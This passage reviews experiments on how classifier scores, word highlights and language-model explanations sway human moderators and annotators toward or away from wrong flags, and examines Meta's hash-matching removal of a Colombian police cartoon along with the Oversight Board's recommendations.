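Snapchat's moderators judged harmless posts about as well with misleading tags as without them, but they saw only two kinds of hint. Other experiments vary the display much more, by adding a classifier's score, highlighting words, explaining a flag correctly or incorrectly, or softening the insults before anyone reads them. Most of their participants were crowdworkers or volunteers, so professionals may react less strongly. The experiments are still useful for identifying which hints can draw reviewers towards a wrong flag and which can help them reject one.

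### Real scores and random ones

In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) asked 100 crowdworkers to judge about 63 posts each. The test included only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators agreed. One display showed only the post. A second added a classifier's score, a third tagged words that marked the writer's intent (such as a threat or a demeaning remark), and a fourth tagged mentions of a social group. The score and both kinds of tags each had a random version, which showed a random number between 0 and 1 or highlighted arbitrary words.

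| Display | Correct answers | Seconds per post | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Classifier's score | 71% | 31.8 | 3.08 |
| Random score | 67% | 33.7 | 3.12 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |

Anything new on the screen can change how people work, for instance by making them read more slowly. The random versions keep that effect but remove the information, so the value of the information is the difference in results between a real aid and its random version. That difference is 4 percentage points for the score and 13 for the intent tags. Compared with showing the post alone, a meaningless hint has effects ranging from nothing for the random score to a loss of 3 points for the random group tags.

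Random scores didn't seem to mislead participants, but the experiment could barely have detected the effect if people had followed them on a quarter of the posts. A random score is right half the time, so participants who did this and otherwise performed as well as usual would have scored about 63% instead of 67%. If the answers were divided evenly among the seven displays, each percentage is based on about 900 answers and has a margin of error of about three points either way.

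A bigger problem with reading the result as independence is that reviewers can follow a random number without becoming less accurate. Suppose a reviewer is torn over 30 posts in 100 and would get 15 of them right by guessing. If the reviewer follows the random number on those 30 instead, they still get about 15 right. In a real review queue, however, every post has a high score, so the same reviewer would remove all 30. Comparing decisions on harmless posts that happened to receive high random numbers with decisions on harmless posts that received low ones would detect this influence. Carvallo and colleagues don't report that comparison, although it would need no new participants.

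They suggest that people couldn't tell a meaningful score from a meaningless one, because participants rated the two nearly equally. That may be true, but the rating measured how certain the model seemed, and random scores can look as certain as real ones. Participants did rate the real tags well above the random tags, and they spent about five seconds longer on posts with random tags, perhaps trying to make sense of them. Readers can compare a highlight with the sentence, so a bad highlight is easier to notice than a bad score.

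The intent tags are the clearest success, at 79% correct against 70% for the classifier alone. But the result doesn't show whether the tags helped participants understand the posts or whether participants followed tags that were usually right. Every intent on the researchers' list is hostile, so the presence or absence of a tag nearly indicates whether the post is hate speech. Snapchat's professionals were no more accurate with tags than without them.

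### The same accuracy with more false positives

Carvallo and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which can hide the false-positive rate, as it did in the Snapchat experiment.

The four groups in the HateBuffer experiment had similar accuracy but may have had quite different false-positive rates. Park and colleagues gave each of the 80 participants 50 hateful and 50 normal comments. One group saw the original wording. For a second group, a grey cover hid the target of each comment. A third read softened versions of the offensive expressions, and a fourth saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

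The paper reports accuracy and recall, here the share of hateful comments that participants deleted. Because the two kinds of comment were equally common, these figures also determine the reviewer false-positive rate, *f*:

*f* = 1 + recall − 2 · accuracy

| Comments as shown | Accuracy | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 79% | 62% | 4% |
| Target hidden | 75% | 54% | 4% |
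| Insults softened | 80% | 67% | 7% |
| Both, with originals on request | 79% | 71% | 13% |

The first and last groups were equally accurate, but the last apparently deleted three times as many harmless comments. At the last group's rates, reviewers of the Twitter queue of 3,200 posts would correctly remove about 13 more posts than at the first group's rates, and wrongly remove about 275 more. Rounding could shift each implied rate by about 1.5 percentage points. The difference may also be due to chance, since each group had 20 people, and Park and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy or recall.

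The interviews suggest a possible reason for this. Participants who read softened comments tried to work out what the writer had originally said, and one often deleted comments after imagining the worst case. Hiding an insult can therefore make a reviewer more suspicious. Softening also raised the average time for 100 comments from 18 minutes to 26.

Participants who could see the original wording often relied on it. One said she looked at the underlined words to check for hateful language. Participants who read softened wording paid more attention to the comment's overall argument. The group that saw the original wording had a false-positive rate of only about 4%, even though looking for insults seems a risky habit for a reviewer.

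The choice of comments probably explains this. Park and colleagues also highlighted words in the normal comments, so that participants couldn't identify hate speech from the highlighting alone, but those words were ordinary subjects and keywords. A participant who deleted every comment with a highlighted insult would seldom have deleted a harmless one. The post about the tram is different because it uses a real insult for a harmless purpose. An experiment would need many harmless comments that contain slurs to show how reliance on explicit words affects such posts.

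### Twelve tweets that a classifier had flagged

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, studied a task closer to the reviewer's. They gave 283 crowdworkers in the United States 12 tweets from the Covid-19 pandemic and told them that an AI system had classified every one as anti-Asian hate. According to the researchers' ground truth, only six were hateful.

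One group saw only the tweet and the classifier's label. A second also saw a saliency map, which highlights the words that contributed most to the label. A third saw a counterfactual explanation, a slightly edited tweet that the classifier would no longer classify as hateful. In one example, the edit changed "chinese virus" to "corona virus". Participants could answer that a tweet was anti-Asian hate, another kind of hate, or not hateful. Either of the first two answers counted as confirming the flag.

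Average accuracy was 47.6% with saliency maps and 46.5% with counterfactuals. For the group without explanations, the paper gives the result only as a chart, and it reports no significant difference between that group and either of the others. The two explanation groups supposedly did differ significantly, with an effect size of 0.34. Effect size here means Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

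*d* = (0.4759 − 0.4651) / 0.106 ≈ 0.10

The printed averages therefore give an effect less than a third of the reported size. With 97 and 93 people in the two groups, a difference this small could easily arise by chance. The reported effect size agrees with the reported significance test, so one of the averages may be a misprint. If the effect size is right, the groups were about 3.6 points apart, or less than half a tweet out of 12. Either way, this is weak evidence for preferring one kind of explanation.

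The low accuracy matters more. The classifier was right about six tweets and wrong about six, so someone who always agreed with it, or always disagreed, would have scored 50%. A score below 50% means that participants confirmed wrong flags more often than right ones. Based on the printed averages, the gap was about 5 percentage points with saliency maps and 7 with counterfactuals.

This still doesn't show how often people confirmed wrong flags. With saliency maps, they could have confirmed 45% of the hateful tweets and 50% of the harmless ones, or 85% and 90%. Neither the main results nor the appendix separates the two. Nguyen and colleagues released their participants' answers, so others could calculate the rate.

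Even the separate rates would need careful interpretation, because the researchers chose the flags in which the classifier had least confidence. Half of these were wrong, whereas 77% of its flags had been right in ordinary testing. Two students had labelled the tweets, and the researchers who collected the tweets kept only those on which both agreed. Participants may sometimes have had good reason to disagree with their labels. With so few tweets, a single doubtful label could change average accuracy by up to eight points.

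Like the Snapchat experiment, this one had no group that judged posts without knowing about the flag. Even the group without explanations answered the question "Do you agree or disagree with the AI prediction?" The scores may therefore be low because the prediction influenced participants or because the tweets were hard to judge.

People who saw saliency maps reported less distress than those without explanations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlighting let them look at a few words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, highlighting also makes context easier to miss, because a reviewer who skims the tram post this way sees only the insult.

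### Explanations that argue for the wrong answer

A stronger test of influence gives people opposite suggestions about the same post. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model, to generate arguments both that a tweet was hateful and that it was not. Then 2,400 crowdworkers rated 100 tweets on a scale from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Different people rated the tweets with and without explanations.

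| Explanation shown | Average rating of non-hateful tweets | Average rating of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |

For non-hateful tweets, a wrong explanation raised the average by about half a point, and reversing the argument moved it by 0.91. Only the argument changed, so these people were following the machine. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers who review labels proposed by a language model also lean towards those labels.

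In one tweet, a user said, in effect, that Twitter should ban Nazis before worrying about the user's own tweets. Three people who saw no explanation rated it 2, 2 and 4. Three others saw an explanation generated by GPT-3, according to which the tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology, nearly the opposite of what the tweet said. They rated it 4, 1 and 4, which changed the majority verdict from harmless to hateful.

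Wang and colleagues estimate that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but this figure is less reliable than the average ratings. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict differed from the one given without an explanation, whether or not the new verdict was wrong. Verdicts from new groups of three people would often differ anyway. If 60% of all raters considered a tweet hateful, and everyone had to choose yes or no, two separate groups of three would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. The original annotators had disagreed on half the tweets in the study, so chance could account for many of the changes. A second round of ratings without explanations would have measured how many verdicts changed by chance.

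Showing both arguments returned the average ratings almost exactly to where they had been, and Wang and colleagues recommend doing so. However, it would slow down a busy review queue. A pair of short explanations averaged 75 words, which takes about 19 seconds to read, as long as Snapchat's moderators spent on a whole decision. The version in which GPT-3 reasoned step by step led to fewer changed verdicts, but it averaged 173 words, which takes about 43 seconds to read. Of 300 people who saw that version, 69 didn't scroll to the end. Because the argument for "hateful" came first, a reviewer who stopped early might read only the case for removal.

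### Can an explanation rescue a harmless post?

In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations could correct mistakes as well as cause them. The 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts, including 10 that looked toxic but were harmless. The researchers drew candidates for these 10 from posts that a toxicity classifier had got wrong, so they were in effect false positives. One was a complaint about constant rain, written in capitals and full of swearing.

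Such posts are common in real queues, since abuse or profanity not aimed at a protected group was the largest source of wrong flags in the audit by Tonneau and colleagues. But swearing about the weather is easier to judge than counterspeech. Only one of the ten posts repeated an offensive claim to reject it, and that claim was about political opinions.

Participants chose among four answers, from allowing the post to blocking it. On the ten misleading harmless posts, they chose the exact answer at the following rates.

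| Explanation | Exact answer correct |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Name of the targeted group only | 57.7% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 53.9% |
| Written by the researchers | 63.7% |

The researchers' explanations improved the results by 7.7 points. For the complaint about rain, a suitable explanation would be that the post uses profanity but expresses no prejudice or hate. This is a useful correction because it directs the reader to what makes the post harmless. GPT-3.5's explanations didn't improve the results at all, even though they were right about nine of the ten posts.

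Some of these mistakes would not have led to removal. For example, choosing "lenient", which adds a warning but leaves the post up, counted as a mistake if the post deserved "allow". When Zhang and colleagues grouped the four answers into toxic and non-toxic, people wrongly called the harmless posts toxic about 22% of the time with GPT-3.5's explanations and 20% with the researchers' own. The study gives no such figure for people without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from avoiding this more serious mistake.

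The 20% is sobering because every one of those explanations gave a correct reason why the post was harmless. It is also four times the rate assumed for the Twitter queue. These ten posts were harder than average, and the participants had only brief training, but some people evidently keep their first impression even when shown a good argument against it.

Bad explanations also misled people about toxic posts. GPT-3.5 described an insulting joke about people from Alabama as a harmless comparison of two websites. Of the people who read this explanation, 39.8% recognized the joke as toxic, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation and 60.0% of those who read the researchers' explanation. These readers failed to recognize a toxic post, but the mechanism is the same as when a reviewer accepts a false claim that a harmless post is toxic.

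All the displays with added text raised the median time per post from about 11 seconds to about 15, even the one that only named the targeted group. Participants found this shorter display more mentally demanding than the full explanations (56% against 41%), and it didn't improve their overall accuracy. A platform that shortens its explanations may therefore lose their benefit without saving much time.

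Newer models have surpassed the ones used in the three studies from 2023. GPT-4, released that year, already judged 80% of the subtly toxic posts in BiasX correctly, compared with 60% for GPT-3.5. Current models would make fewer mistakes like the one about Alabama, but reviewers might not catch those that remain, because a reviewer who has read a hundred sound explanations has less reason to question the next.

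### Choosing a hint that adds something

Most of these displays explain why the classifier flagged a post. For a wrong flag, that means repeating the evidence that misled the classifier in the first place. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, take a different approach. They train a language model to find facts that matter to the decision but that an earlier recommendation has not taken into account. They define the value of such a hint as

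value = best expected result with the recommendation and the hint − best expected result with the recommendation alone

The queue of 900 hateful and 100 harmless posts from the previous section illustrates this. With the flag alone, a reviewer does best by removing every post, which gives 900 correct decisions. If the display also highlights slurs in quotation marks, which appear in 10 hateful and 30 harmless posts, the reviewer can clear those 40 and make 920 correct decisions, a gain of 20 per 1,000 posts.

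This is the most a perfectly rational reviewer could gain, and BiasX suggests that real people would gain less. It is still a sensible design rule. For the tram post, the display should highlight "shouted at me" as well as the insult, and for the wampum belt, the artist's statement of purpose. Guo and colleagues report that their hints improved people's decisions in controlled tests, including a moderation experiment whose design they registered in advance.

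Unlike Nguyen and colleagues' study, that experiment also had the same participants judge toxicity with no AI signal, with only an AI label and with other hints. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of the label on its own, provided the results separate harmless posts from toxic ones.

### Separating the flag from the difficulty of the post

The designs differ in which comparisons they allow.

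| Study | What varied | Did anyone judge without a machine verdict? | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvallo and colleagues | Real and random scores and tags | Yes | Not reported |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Type of explanation | No | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Direction of the argument | Yes | Average ratings only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality of the explanation | Yes | Reported for two displays |
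| Park and colleagues | Wording of the comment | Yes, everyone | Calculable |

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that people follow a machine's argument, and BiasX provides the best evidence that a good explanation corrects some errors. Because an explanation gives a verdict and a reason together, neither study isolates the effect of the verdict. The score display tested by Carvallo and colleagues is the closest to a plain flag, but they don't report separate results for harmless posts.

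Agreement among annotators is a poor measure of whether a model's hints influence their labels. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which presents a dataset of hateful posts, had the same annotators label some posts with a model's hints and 500 new posts without them. Their kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, and the paper concludes that the hints had little influence. But hints could make all the annotators more likely to choose "hateful" without changing how often they agree. The posts also differed between the two conditions. Detecting an influence would require comparing the labels given to the same posts with and without hints.

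A better experiment would use two kinds of harmless post, those that a classifier had wrongly flagged and ordinary ones chosen at random. Moderators would judge both kinds with and without a notice saying that a classifier had flagged the post. No moderator would see the same post twice, and the share of hateful posts would be the same throughout. Posts with notices and posts without them would have to appear in separate sessions, because otherwise the lack of a notice would suggest that a post was harmless.

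The results might look like this invented example, which gives the share of harmless posts that moderators would remove.

| Harmless posts | No notice | Notice of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Wrongly flagged by the classifier | 4.0% | 5.0% |

In this example, moderators remove 5% of wrongly flagged posts when they know about the flag, and 1.5% of ordinary posts when they see no notice. Of the 3.5-point difference, 2.5 points arise because wrongly flagged posts are harder to judge, so people make more mistakes on them even without a notice. The notice accounts for the remaining point. It makes almost no difference to ordinary posts, so here a flag mainly affects decisions that were already difficult.

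Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% would take about 6,700 judgements of wrongly flagged posts in each condition. That is more than three times as many as the Snapchat experiment collected for harmless posts in each display. If half the posts were hateful and each took 18 seconds, the two conditions would require about 135 hours of review, or five and a half hours from each of 25 moderators. The ordinary posts would add to that, but a large platform could easily provide the time.

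If most of the errors came from the notice, a platform could prevent many wrongful removals with little effort by hiding it until the reviewer had made a first decision. Hiding it would hardly help if most errors came from the posts themselves. In that case, the platform would do better to give reviewers more context and clearer guidance on quotation and counterspeech.

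## The MIT experiment: labels proposed by a language model and approved by people

Reviewers' verdicts are the easiest ground truth to get for testing a classifier, since the platform already has them, but reviewers reach those verdicts knowing what the classifier flagged. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that measured how much this knowledge can distort a model's score. Some people labeled texts unaided, while others reviewed labels that a language model had proposed. The researchers then graded the model against each group's answers.

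### Tagging themes in conversations

Participants read excerpts from community conversations and ticked the themes that each speaker mentioned. The task did not involve detecting hate speech. Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from New York, where residents had talked about the pandemic and whether to get vaccinated. The 20 possible labels included the influence of family and friends, and mistrust of the vaccine. Another 200 excerpts came from Boston and had 41 possible labels.

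The 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations. Five people labelled each excerpt under each condition, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a plain line of text, as a line marked "AI", or as answers already highlighted on the form. They could ignore these suggestions. The researchers also repeated the plain-text version with the Boston excerpts and with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

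The suggestions did not save time, although the researchers had registered a prediction in advance that they would. On the New York excerpts, the control group took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, and the groups with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79. Some of the extra time may have gone to an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions felt more confident in their answers but did no better on a few test questions with clear answers.

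Annotators who saw GPT-4's labels also accepted most of them. Depending on the display, between 81% and 87% of the labels were chosen by a majority of annotators, compared with only 40% in the control group. All five annotators agreed on 38% of the labels when the form highlighted them in advance, compared with 8% in the control group.

Requiring a majority did not remove the model's influence and may have made it look larger. Suppose a suggestion raises each person's chance of choosing a doubtful label from 40% to 70%. The chance that at least three of five people choose it then rises from 32% to 84%, close to the change in the experiment. Several reviewers who have all seen the same suggestion therefore protect a harmless post less well than the same number of reviewers who haven't seen it.

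The suggestions would also have changed a researcher's conclusions. The control group labeled only 4 of the 200 New York speakers as basing their decisions on data, which made this the least common personal motivation. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text labeled 19 speakers that way.

### A better score for the same answers

Schroeder and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall, applied here to the model's labels instead of flags:

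F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18.

The table gives GPT-4's F1 for some of the New York labels.

| Theme | Ground truth from unaided people | Ground truth from people who saw GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
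| Trust and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Life after the pandemic | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's answers are the same in both columns, and only the ground truth differs. The model proposes a label, and people accept it as reasonable, even though they would not have thought of it themselves. The researcher then compares the model's label with the accepted one and finds a match. Llama's average rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79.

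The higher score may be the more accurate one. People with 20 boxes to consider will overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their speakers, found cases like this. In one, the language model caught a clue that someone was vegetarian, an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which the annotators had missed. The MIT experiment had no expert answers to distinguish such reminders from mere deference to the model, so it can't establish which score is closer to the truth. It does show that the score depends heavily on whether the annotators had seen the model's labels.

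### From themes to hate speech

Moderators also have to interpret what someone meant, and often more than one answer is defensible. The MIT annotators showed low to moderate agreement, and even the trained annotators in the Twitter audit agreed only moderately. A suggestion can influence people more when they could accept either answer.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to moderation. A moderator answers the same question about every post, so a flag can't draw their attention to a category they overlooked. Adding a doubtful theme also does little harm, whereas confirming a wrong flag removes someone's post. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence, and misleading tags had no measurable effect on Snapchat's professionals. But when a moderator makes a mistake by deferring to a flag, the mistake is always towards removal.

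The measurement problem also arises in moderation, even if moderators rarely defer to the classifier, because any wrongly confirmed flag creates it, whatever the reason. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts, of which 600 are hateful and 400 harmless. Reviewers remove 580 of the hateful posts and 100 of the harmless ones. The platform can check the results against the reviewers' verdicts, or against labels from experts who saw neither the flags nor the verdicts.

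| | Experts' labels as ground truth | Reviewers' verdicts as ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Flags counted as correct | 600 | 680 |
| Precision of the flags | 60% | 68% |
| Precision after review | 85% | 100% |
| Wrongful removals counted | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless posts actually removed | 100 | 100 |

In the right-hand column, the 100 wrongly confirmed flags count as the classifier's successes, and the 20 hateful posts that reviewers cleared count as its mistakes. Precision after review is 100% by definition, because each removed post was labeled hate speech by a reviewer.

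The measured precision of the flags can even rise when reviewers make more mistakes. If they remove 160 of the harmless posts instead of 100, it rises from 68% to 74%. X uses a model's past accuracy to decide whether to act on its flags automatically or send them to human reviewers. A platform that does this might conclude that it no longer needs reviewers because the ones it has defer to the model.

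### Who corrects a wrong suggestion?

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that had undisputed answers, which the MIT experiment lacked, but no control group like MIT's. The researchers asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

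Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the rules about which emissions count to spot. In moderation, the comparable error is a wrong flag on a post that a policy allowance protects. People spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong, so haste doesn't explain the difficulty.

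The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, which an earlier survey had measured for just under half of the participants. Sceptics overlooked fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

The researchers could, however, randomly vary how much effort it took to disagree. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they let more errors through than the other half. Their accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. This difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

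This result suggests a risk in asking reviewers to record which policy allowance applies, as Meta considered after the wampum belt case. If reviewers have to give an explanation only when they clear a post, they may clear fewer posts. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections. A platform could similarly ask a separate team to add the reasons to a sample of cleared posts.

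A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. It was only £0.75, but a larger one would not help people who had misunderstood the rule. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, so a few early mistakes may not make reviewers wary.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

One remedy is to reveal the model's labels only after annotators have chosen their own, as *WhoSaidIt* does. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but that people tended to perform better with the designs they liked less.

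In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of judging before seeing an AI's flags. They had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the flags immediately, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The first group confirmed 71% of the flags, and the second confirmed 65%. Where the AI was wrong about findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the false-positive rate was 41% in the first group and 36% in the second, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance. Both groups took about three minutes per image.

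A sharper comparison uses findings that scored just above and just below 0.6, the AI's threshold for flagging, because they were much alike except for the flag. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a gap of 28 points. Those who judged before seeing the flags reported 25% and 40%. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the flags, so their 15-point gap probably reflects differences between the findings themselves. Subtracting it from the 28-point gap gives a rough estimate of about 13 points for the flag's effect. A platform could make the same comparison if its reviewers also judged posts that scored just below the threshold.

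Judging first did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. The AI was better at the task than they were, and those who judged first also followed less of its good advice. Judging first makes most sense when the reviewer's job is to catch the machine's mistakes.

However, people who first judge a case correctly on their own may change their minds after seeing bad advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged fictional defendants with help from a supposed AI, which was wrong in the last of three cases. In that case, 66% of those who had not yet seen the advice judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. In their final decisions, after seeing the advice, only 43% of the people who judged first were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had the advice from the start.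 A second experiment with 260 people also found no lasting benefit from judging first.

The radiologists may have stuck to their answers because they were experts. With less experienced reviewers, a platform should treat the first judgement as the verdict, or at least keep a record of it. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), deciding first gave people little protection from the AI's influence when it then explained why its answer was better than theirs.

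Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, with the AI giving a second opinion and another person settling disagreements. In a queue of flagged posts, the classifier has already marked every post as hate speech, so the second person would recheck only the posts that the first reviewer clears. If the first reviewer wrongly confirms a flag, the reviewer and the classifier agree, so nobody would look at the post again.

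### Blind audits

To find those mistakes, a platform can have experts relabel a random sample of decisions without seeing the flag, the score or the first verdict. In a large queue with the same proportions as the invented example, experts who relabelled 400 removed posts would find about 59 harmless ones. The platform could then estimate that 15% of its removals were wrongful, give or take 3.5 percentage points.

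*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that Facebook already labels a sample of the content people see to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. This sample doesn't depend on the classifier's flags, but it contains too few removed posts to measure wrongful removals, so an audit needs a separate sample of removed posts.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" of posts that specialists have labelled. Pinterest uses it to score both human reviewers and language models, including on their false-positive rates. If reviewers agree with one another but not with the specialists, they probably share a misunderstanding of the policy and need retraining on it. Scores based on the reviewers' own verdicts would not reveal this. The published example concerns adult content, but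 the method would work for counterspeech if the set contained enough of it.

None of this tests whether audits reduce wrongful removals. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), warns that inspections can detect problems but not solve them. Auditors also make mistakes, as Yang and colleagues point out, so difficult posts need more than one expert.

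### Hidden test items

A platform can also mix posts with known answers into the ordinary queue, as the medical labelling app did with images. Many airports do something similar, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Their software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage to measure screeners' performance and give them regular feedback. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the output of AI agents for the same purpose.

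Adding cancerous cells to the known images in the labelling app also made people miss fewer of these cells in the other images. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar effect in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), in which students looked for a rare letter T among similar shapes. Mixing in known examples of the T helped the students find more of the others without more false alarms. The improvement seems to have come from making the T appear more common, not from feedback alone.

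However, when students searched for both T and O but the test items contained only one of these letters, they improved only at finding that letter. If moderators behave similarly, testing them on news reports that quote slurs might not help them recognize a victim's testimony, such as the post about the tram. A platform would need test posts for each kind of harmless use that its reviewers misjudge. But missing a letter is very different from misreading a sentence, so only a test on moderators could show whether the same limit applies to them.

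TSPA adds that test posts have to look exactly like ordinary ones, which is difficult when reviewers can check a user's history. A reviewer who recognizes a test will probably take more care with it than with other posts, so the platform will underestimate how many harmless posts that reviewer removes.

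## The Colombian police cartoon: a reviewer's mistake repeated by machine

A reviewer who wrongly removes a post normally harms one author. The harm spreads if the platform applies the verdict to other posts, either by searching for copies or by training a classifier on it. Searching for copies works faster. In 2022, the Oversight Board examined a case from Colombia in which this method went wrong.

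### A cartoon in the wrong bank

In September 2020, during widespread protests over a killing by police, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police, showing three officers kicking and beating a person bleeding on the ground, with the Spanish words for "Baton and Kick". Meta's software removed the comment 16 months later, in January 2022, although it had only three views and nobody had reported it. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the cartoon matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, which stores images that Meta's reviewers have already judged.

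To find a match, the software converts each image into a hash, a string of data that serves as a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes in the bank. The software does not interpret the picture. Depending on the bank, Meta deletes the matching posts, covers them with a warning or leaves them alone because reviewers found the image harmless. Meta can apply a bank to new uploads only or to older posts as well, which is how a comment from 2020 could disappear in 2022.

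A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organizations, under Meta's rule on dangerous individuals and organizations, so the removal had nothing to do with hate speech. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, against inciting violence. Meta accepted that both decisions were wrong and restored the comment only after the Board selected the case, about a month after the removal.

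Meta also has banks for hate speech, where even a correct entry can cause wrongful removals. Suppose a reviewer rightly banks a racist cartoon, and someone reposts it with the caption "A colleague sent me this, and I've reported him". The caption makes the post harmless, but the hash covers only the picture. Removing the image from the bank would also let racist posts through, so a platform that wants to protect people who condemn such images has to send at least some matches to a reviewer.

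Mistakes can also spread between companies. In a comment on the case, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) pointed out that Meta takes part in a hash database that several companies share to detect terrorist content. But CDT thought the cartoon was probably in a bank of Meta's own.

### Why 210 successful appeals changed nothing

Meta's software removed the same cartoon from many other posts. Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won. Meta barred the Oversight Board from publishing the total number of removals, saying the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

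Each successful appeal restored one post but left the picture in the bank, so the software could keep removing it elsewhere. Meta had an alert for banked images that attracted many successful appeals, and it went off around the time the comment was removed, notifying an engineering team. A month later the cartoon was still in the bank, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for rechecking it.

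Unlike the wampum belt reviewers, most people who reviewed this image got it right. They misjudged it in only 5 of 215 appeals, or 2.3%. For banks under this rule, Meta required two reviewers to agree before adding an image. If both had that error rate and their errors were unrelated, they would wrongly add the cartoon about once in 1,850 attempts. A mistake that rare can still happen when reviewers consider many thousands of images, and here nothing corrected it afterwards.

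Very few appeals would have been needed to expose the mistake. Suppose one image in 100 in the bank is there by mistake, and appeals succeed 98% of the time against mistaken entries and 5% of the time against correct ones. Three successful appeals in a row are then about 7,500 times as likely for a mistaken entry as for a correct one, which changes the odds that the entry is a mistake from 99 to 1 against to about 76 to 1 in favour.

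The calculation depends on appeal reviewers recognizing the error. If they also misread the image, which could easily happen with a picture that quotes hateful words, the appeals fail and no alert goes off.

A bank's accuracy also depends on whether one counts images or posts. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 images, with 990 correct entries that have 20 copies each and 10 mistakes that have 2,000 copies each. The bank is 99% accurate by image, but 20,000 of the 39,800 removals are wrongful. The copy numbers are invented, but a protest cartoon is the sort of picture people share widely.

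### What the Board asked for and what Meta did

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta recheck banked images that draw many appeals, many of them successful; limit the time between selecting an image for rechecking and removing it from the bank; and publish the banks' error rates for each policy.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* accepts the first two in part. It describes an "appeals circuit breaker", already used for some banks, which suspends action on an image after a few successful appeals so that people can review it again. If they find it harmless, they move it to an "ignore" bank, which prevents further removals.

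Meta refused to publish error rates in the form the Board wanted. It argued that figures for individual banks could confuse people, because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a reasonable point about moderation in general, but it applies poorly to this case, because the later step corrected 210 posts without removing the cause of the errors.

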